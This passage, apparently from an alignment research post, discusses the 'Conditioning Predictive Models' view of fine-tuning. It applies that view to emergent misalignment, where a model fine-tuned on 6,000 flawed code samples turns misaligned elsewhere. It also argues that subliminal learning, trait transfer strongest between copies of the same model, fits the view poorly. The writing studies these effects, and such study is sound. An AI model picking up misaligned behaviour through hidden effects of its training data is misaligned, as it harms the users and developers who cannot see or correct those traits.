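*Conditioning Predictive Models* also treats fine-tuning as a way of setting conditions, like a very long prompt. On that view, 6,000 pieces of flawed code are evidence about their author, and emergent misalignment is the model's prediction of how that author would behave elsewhere. Subliminal learning is harder to explain this way, because the transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, whereas any good predictor should be able to use evidence about the author. Developers who choose prompts and fine-tuning data for their meaning would therefore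 still miss some of the data's effects on the model.
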